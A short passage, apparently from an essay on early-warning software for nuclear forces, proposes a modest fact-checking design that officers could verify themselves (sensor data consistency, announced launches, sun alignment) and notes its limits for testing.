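A more modest version, in which the software looks for specific facts instead of making an argument, would be easier to test. For example, it could check whether the raw sensor data match the processed message, whether anyone has announced a rocket launch, and whether the sun is in line with the satellite and the missile field. Officers could confirm each fact themselves. Engineers could measure how often the software finds such facts during exercises and real missile launches, though its performance in a large nuclear attack would remain untested.
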